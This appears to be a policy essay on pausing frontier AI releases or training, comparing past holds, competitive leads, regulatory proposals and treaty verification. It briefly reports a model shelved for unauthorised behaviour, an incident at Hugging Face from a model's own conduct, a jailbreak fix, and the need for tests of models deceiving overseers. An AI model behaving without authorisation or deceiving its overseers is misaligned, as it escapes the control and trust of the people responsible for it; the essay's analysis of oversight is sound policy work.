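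These are mostly claims from unnamed people about models that outsiders can't examine, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. But Mowshowitz relays a complaint that a framework Anthropic wrote to comply with California's AI law has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

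During a long hold, customers also can't find and report a model's faults. If developers keep their best models internal, the public learns about them from risk reports, a few evaluators and worried employees.

### What the companies were waiting for

| Case | Length | What it waited for | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Nine months | Evidence about misuse and ways to detect the text | Universities, and anyone using the smaller versions |
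| First Claude, 2022 | Several months | More safety testing | Almost nobody |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Almost a week | A test of whether it could help make weapons | Almost nobody at the time |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | About four months | Filters, and repairs to other companies' software | Partner companies and government testers |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | At least a week | A fix for one jailbreak | Officials and Amazon |
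| GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, 2026 | Restricted from launch | Safeguards against misuse | A small group of testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Shelved in September | Control over unauthorised behaviour | Almost nobody |
| Anthropic's release hold, 2026 | No fixed end | Better detection of misuse | Embedded evaluators, in part |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 2026 | At least six weeks | Security of the weights, and alignment | Embedded evaluators, in part |
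| Anthropic's waiting period, 2026 | 14 days for each model | No condition, only time | Embedded evaluators, in part |

None of these releases was held back until scientists could explain the network. If OpenAI had made such an explanation a condition for releasing GPT-2, the model might still be unreleased. OpenAI's 2023 experiment explained very few of GPT-2's neurons well, and researchers dispute Cammarata's more hopeful estimate. Almost nobody worries about GPT-2 now, because it is so weak by current standards.

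Companies aren't good judges of how much understanding a safe release requires, because they lose money while they wait and can choose conditions they expect to meet. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside Anthropic's models, according to Infobae. Ten days later, the company released another model. The release shows that Anthropic doesn't make understanding its models a condition of release, but it doesn't show that this policy is right.

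The record suggests that understanding how a model works matters less for some dangers than for others. When the danger was misuse, developers could end a hold by adding filters, choosing who got access or giving defenders time to prepare. They needed to know what the model could do, which testing can partly reveal, but not how it did it. Mythos is the clearest example, although the dispute over Fable 5 shows that even a well-tested filter can leave officials unsatisfied.

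When the danger comes from the model's own behavior, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, a developer has a better reason to wait until it knows why the model misbehaves. But such a model is dangerous as soon as its developer starts running it, so a rule that requires understanding only before release would apply too late to prevent another accident like the one at Hugging Face.

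## Whether a pause could last and who could enforce it

Delays in releasing models have so far mostly lasted weeks or months. Researchers who estimate how long it will take to understand neural networks usually expect it to take years, so a pause that lasted until then would be far longer than any company has yet held back a model.

### How long a lead lasts

Estimates of how long the research would take depend on what people hope to learn. Lindsey's team at Anthropic favours work that could improve safety within 18 months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but in 2025 he expected it to take five to ten years before interpretability could reliably diagnose very advanced models. Simon and colleagues hope to solve their ten open problems within a decade. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*,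 thinks research on AI's risks "could easily take decades" to mature, though that research covers much more than how networks work internally.

The leads that a pause would use up are shorter. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that the gap between the leading American developers is rarely more than "a few months", and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the best open-weights models about four months behind the frontier. These figures depend on the choice of models and tests. Freedom Bunker also reports that a Chinese open-weights model published in November came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index.

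Suppose one American company stops training while everyone else continues at the same speed. If "a few months" means three, its rivals would be in these positions when it started again:

| Length of hold | Nearest American rival | Best open-weights models | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 7 weeks behind | 11 weeks behind | 4½ to 10½ months behind |
| Six months | 3 months ahead | 2 months ahead | Between level and 6 months behind |
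| Five years | 4¾ years ahead | 4⅔ years ahead | 4 to 4½ years ahead |

A company can withstand a six-week pause, the length of Anthropic's current delay, but nobody will figure out how a neural network works in that time. Six months might be long enough for some useful safety research, but the company would lose its lead over domestic competitors. A five-year pause would probably put it out of business.

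If every American company stopped together, none would lose ground to another, and China's progress would limit how long the pause could last. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and use American discoveries, and a halt would deprive them of much of this help. With China in the agreement, the forecasters think a slowdown could last years and potentially decades. There would therefore be time for a research programme of five to ten years only if China joined the pause.

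Under a release pause, the developer keeps its technical lead, so the table describes what is on sale rather than who is ahead technically. Three months into a six-month hold, a rival would start selling a model better than the one withheld, and a month later anyone could download one as good. A hold meant to prevent misuse would therefore stop working after four months unless the developers of open-weights models had joined it.

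A release pause might also slow those developers down, because they can't imitate a model that nobody has released. *America First*, a post in the newsletter mtslive, suggests that keeping American capabilities from the public could slow AI progress elsewhere without a treaty, while American companies kept their lead internally. The author calls this speculation and would like someone to measure how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes in American export controls on chips. A release pause wouldn't close those loopholes.

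Model theft could invalidate all these figures. AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so China might get a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. A pause spent improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead than racing would.

### What happens when a pause ends

If training continues during a release pause, the public misses the intermediate models and faces a much larger jump in ability when releases resume. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every four months. After two years it would have six that nobody outside the company had used. It could spread the change out by releasing one every two months, but it would still be finishing new models, so the backlog would take another two years to clear. Each company would be tempted to skip to its newest model before a rival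 did.

Supporters of a pause can reply that society would also have had two more years to prepare. Legislators could write rules, and software companies could repair old systems. Amodei similarly says that slowing down in general would give the public more time to decide how it wants people to use AI. But people need some idea of what they are preparing for. Anthropic's partners could repair their software before Mythos came out because they had the model. If companies kept everything secret during a pause, everyone else would spend the time preparing for systems they knew only from rumours. A release pause would work better if developers had to publish test results for the models they held back and give some outsiders access.

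One of AI Futures Project's proposals would shrink the jump by barring companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after they finish training it. Companies would then probably sell each model before using it to help build the next one, so the public would often get to use it first.

A training pause creates a different problem, because companies might keep buying chips. If they doubled their computing power every year for five years, they would have 32 times as much, and a training run that used to take three months would take about three days. AI Futures Project calls this unused computing power "dry tinder" and warns that AI could advance extremely fast if an international agreement collapsed. The danger is greatest if that happens before the research has succeeded. A pause that collapses could therefore be worse than slower development that governments can sustain.

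### What regulators could block

Amodei wants Congress to regulate the few companies at or near the frontier. His November essay sets out five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would report serious incidents.
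2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
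5. An agency could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no levels.

Waiting before putting a new model to work on the next one would give human researchers time to study it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). By the formula for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a 90-day wait would set a developer back 30 days if the new model made research 1.5 times as fast. At that rate, a lead of six to 12 months over China would last six to 12 generations of models if China didn't wait. That makes the wait feasible, but researchers would have at most three months to study each model.

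None of the five principles requires anyone to explain a network before its release. The fifth could come close if an agency decided that a very capable model wasn't safe until its developer knew why it behaved as it did.

Six weeks before the essay, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress, and it was much weaker. It would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or severely injured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other department could have stopped a model. A company could therefore have released a model that nobody understood, as long as nobody could show that a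 catastrophe was imminent.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out whether some of Amodei's ideas could become law. Mowshowitz quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that offering Congress a weak bill invites it to settle for one. The draft would also have overridden state laws on incident reports and outside evaluation. Amodei now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

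OpenAI's proposal is vaguer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold. For the first threshold, these safeguards should focus on whether people can monitor the model.

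Of the two companies' proposals, OpenAI's comes closer to delaying progress until models are understood, because monitoring a model's reasoning is a limited kind of understanding. But Altman and Brockman don't give thresholds or explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) also reports that Pachocki admitted developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

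AI Futures Project proposes rules that inspectors could check more easily. The simplest would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would pause training but let them keep earning money from their existing models. A milder version would reserve 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all of that research, so they would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety research.

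The forecasters' preferred system would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep it below a limit such as 1 per cent a month. If three companies stayed at that limit, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. The forecasters chose the 1 per cent figure because they doubt the United States could do much better while staying ahead of China, but they admit it is enormously high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI company well enough to distinguish 1 per cent from 3, so assessors would need to understand the models far better to apply the limit fairly.

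| Proposal | What the authorities could stop | When | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Training, internal use or release | Unacceptable risk, or safety lagging behind capability | A government agency |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use | Imminent danger of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge |
| OpenAI's limits | Progress past a threshold | Safeguards not demonstrated | Not specified |
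| AI Futures Project's risk limit | Any work that takes a company over the limit | Estimated risk too high | Government, using outside assessors |

### Inspectors, treaties and tests

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down, or specify a date or level of capability at which one should. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being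 Able to Pace*, thinks the statement was so effective partly because of the distinction between preparing to intervene and intervening.

The signatories were right that the tools are missing. In his September essay, Amodei compared an international speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

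A release pause is the easiest kind to verify, since anyone can check whether a model is on sale. A training pause would be harder. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies would be enough to verify one within a single country. For a pause between countries, it wants devices attached to data centres to show what the chips are doing, and a way to find undeclared data centres.

Some supporters of a treaty think governments should agree on it before they build any research institution. They believe that a catastrophe could come within a few years, and that the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, not a lack of research. They would first prohibit certain capabilities or uses, then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They point out that the EU passed its AI Act before anyone had settled all the technical thresholds.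 They think a "CERN for AI" would probably become one more laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies.

If both premises are true, this is a strong argument about what to do first, because a laboratory that takes five years to produce results can't prevent a disaster in three. But inspectors need something to measure. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment because physicists worked out long ago what it is and why it matters. A treaty that banned models from deceiving their overseers would need a reliable test for deception, which only research can supply. Inspectors could already check computing power, security, incident reports and the results of dangerous-capability tests, so governments could sign a treaty on those things now and fund the research that would let them add others. The treaty and the laboratory compete more for politicians' attention than for money.

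A country also has to want the treaty. The New Indian Express reports that researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a race between two countries. Suppose the trailing country expects to gain 20 from racing while its rival pauses, but sees a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100. Racing is worth 20 − 10 = 10, so it races. If it thought it would lose 300 in the catastrophe, racing would be worth 20 − 30 = −10 and it would pause too. The researchers found that greater fear of a catastrophe stops the trailing country from racing, but having fewer chips does not. Sharing evidence of danger with China might therefore do more to bring about a pause than export controls, and better tools for examining networks could help produce such evidence.

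### What governments can do now

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers took effect in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But they mainly cover what companies offer in Europe. The Commission can't retrieve open weights that people have downloaded, and an American company that disliked an order could leave the European market and carry on elsewhere.

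The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in October, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary. Amodei's November essay named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit he wants, as Tech Trenches points out.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Their earlier draft relied on audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At the maximum rate, a violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the $81.3 billion that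 Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. A company that expected to earn billions from a new model might pay the fines rather than comply.

President Trump has refused to slow AI down, answering Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI, wins". Yet his administration has done more than any other to stop particular releases. Its export controls kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Nolan reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. The government can evidently stop a release within days, but it has no published standard for when to do so and is not obliged to act.

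The talks with China are at an early stage. In September the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help build trust, but it doesn't limit what either country trains or releases. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to chips. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei considers an agreement on a global pause "unlikely". Neither government currently supports a pause that could last long enough for the research.

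### Large companies and powerful officials

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules in order to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Complying would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If tests, auditors and lawyers cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a company with $500 million would spend 10 per cent. Amodei would exempt companies that aren't near the frontier, but a newcomer that hoped to overtake Anthropic would have to bear these costs as it neared the frontier.

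The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is how companies capture their regulators. UA.News reports his view that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and most of them distrust the industry. The leaked draft bill is some evidence against him, since Anthropic was circulating it privately and it was weaker than what Amodei later asked for in public. But the leak led the company to promise changes, which supports his point about public attention.

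Some of the rules would hurt the leading companies most. Only a company with a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build another, and its rivals could catch up in the meantime. If the rule helps rivals catch up, it can't also protect the leaders' position. One critic on social media accused Amodei of wanting rivals to catch up, because he thought Anthropic was behind.

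How a release pause affects competition depends on how legislators write it. A ban on all new models would protect whichever companies were ahead when it began. A ban only on models more capable than those already on sale would let smaller companies catch up with the leaders, who couldn't release anything more capable. It would also allow ordinary improvements, such as cheaper models of the same ability, but it would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

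The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but concedes that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and shut down its best models four months later.

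*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on the website AI Snake Oil, goes further and argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be more like electricity. It recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. That would be the better policy if AI advanced slowly enough for people to repair the damage from each failure, but it offers less protection against a failure that nobody could repair.

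Legislators can keep these powers and still limit their abuse. AI Futures Project notes that a government can't easily punish one company with a rule that sets a fixed share of computing power, because the same number applies to everyone, whereas a risk assessment depends on somebody's judgement. Where a rule has to rely on judgement, the law could require published reasons, a court hearing and an order that expires unless a judge renews it. A rule against releasing models until people understand them would need these protections more than most, because an official who wanted to block a model could always find something about it that nobody has explained.
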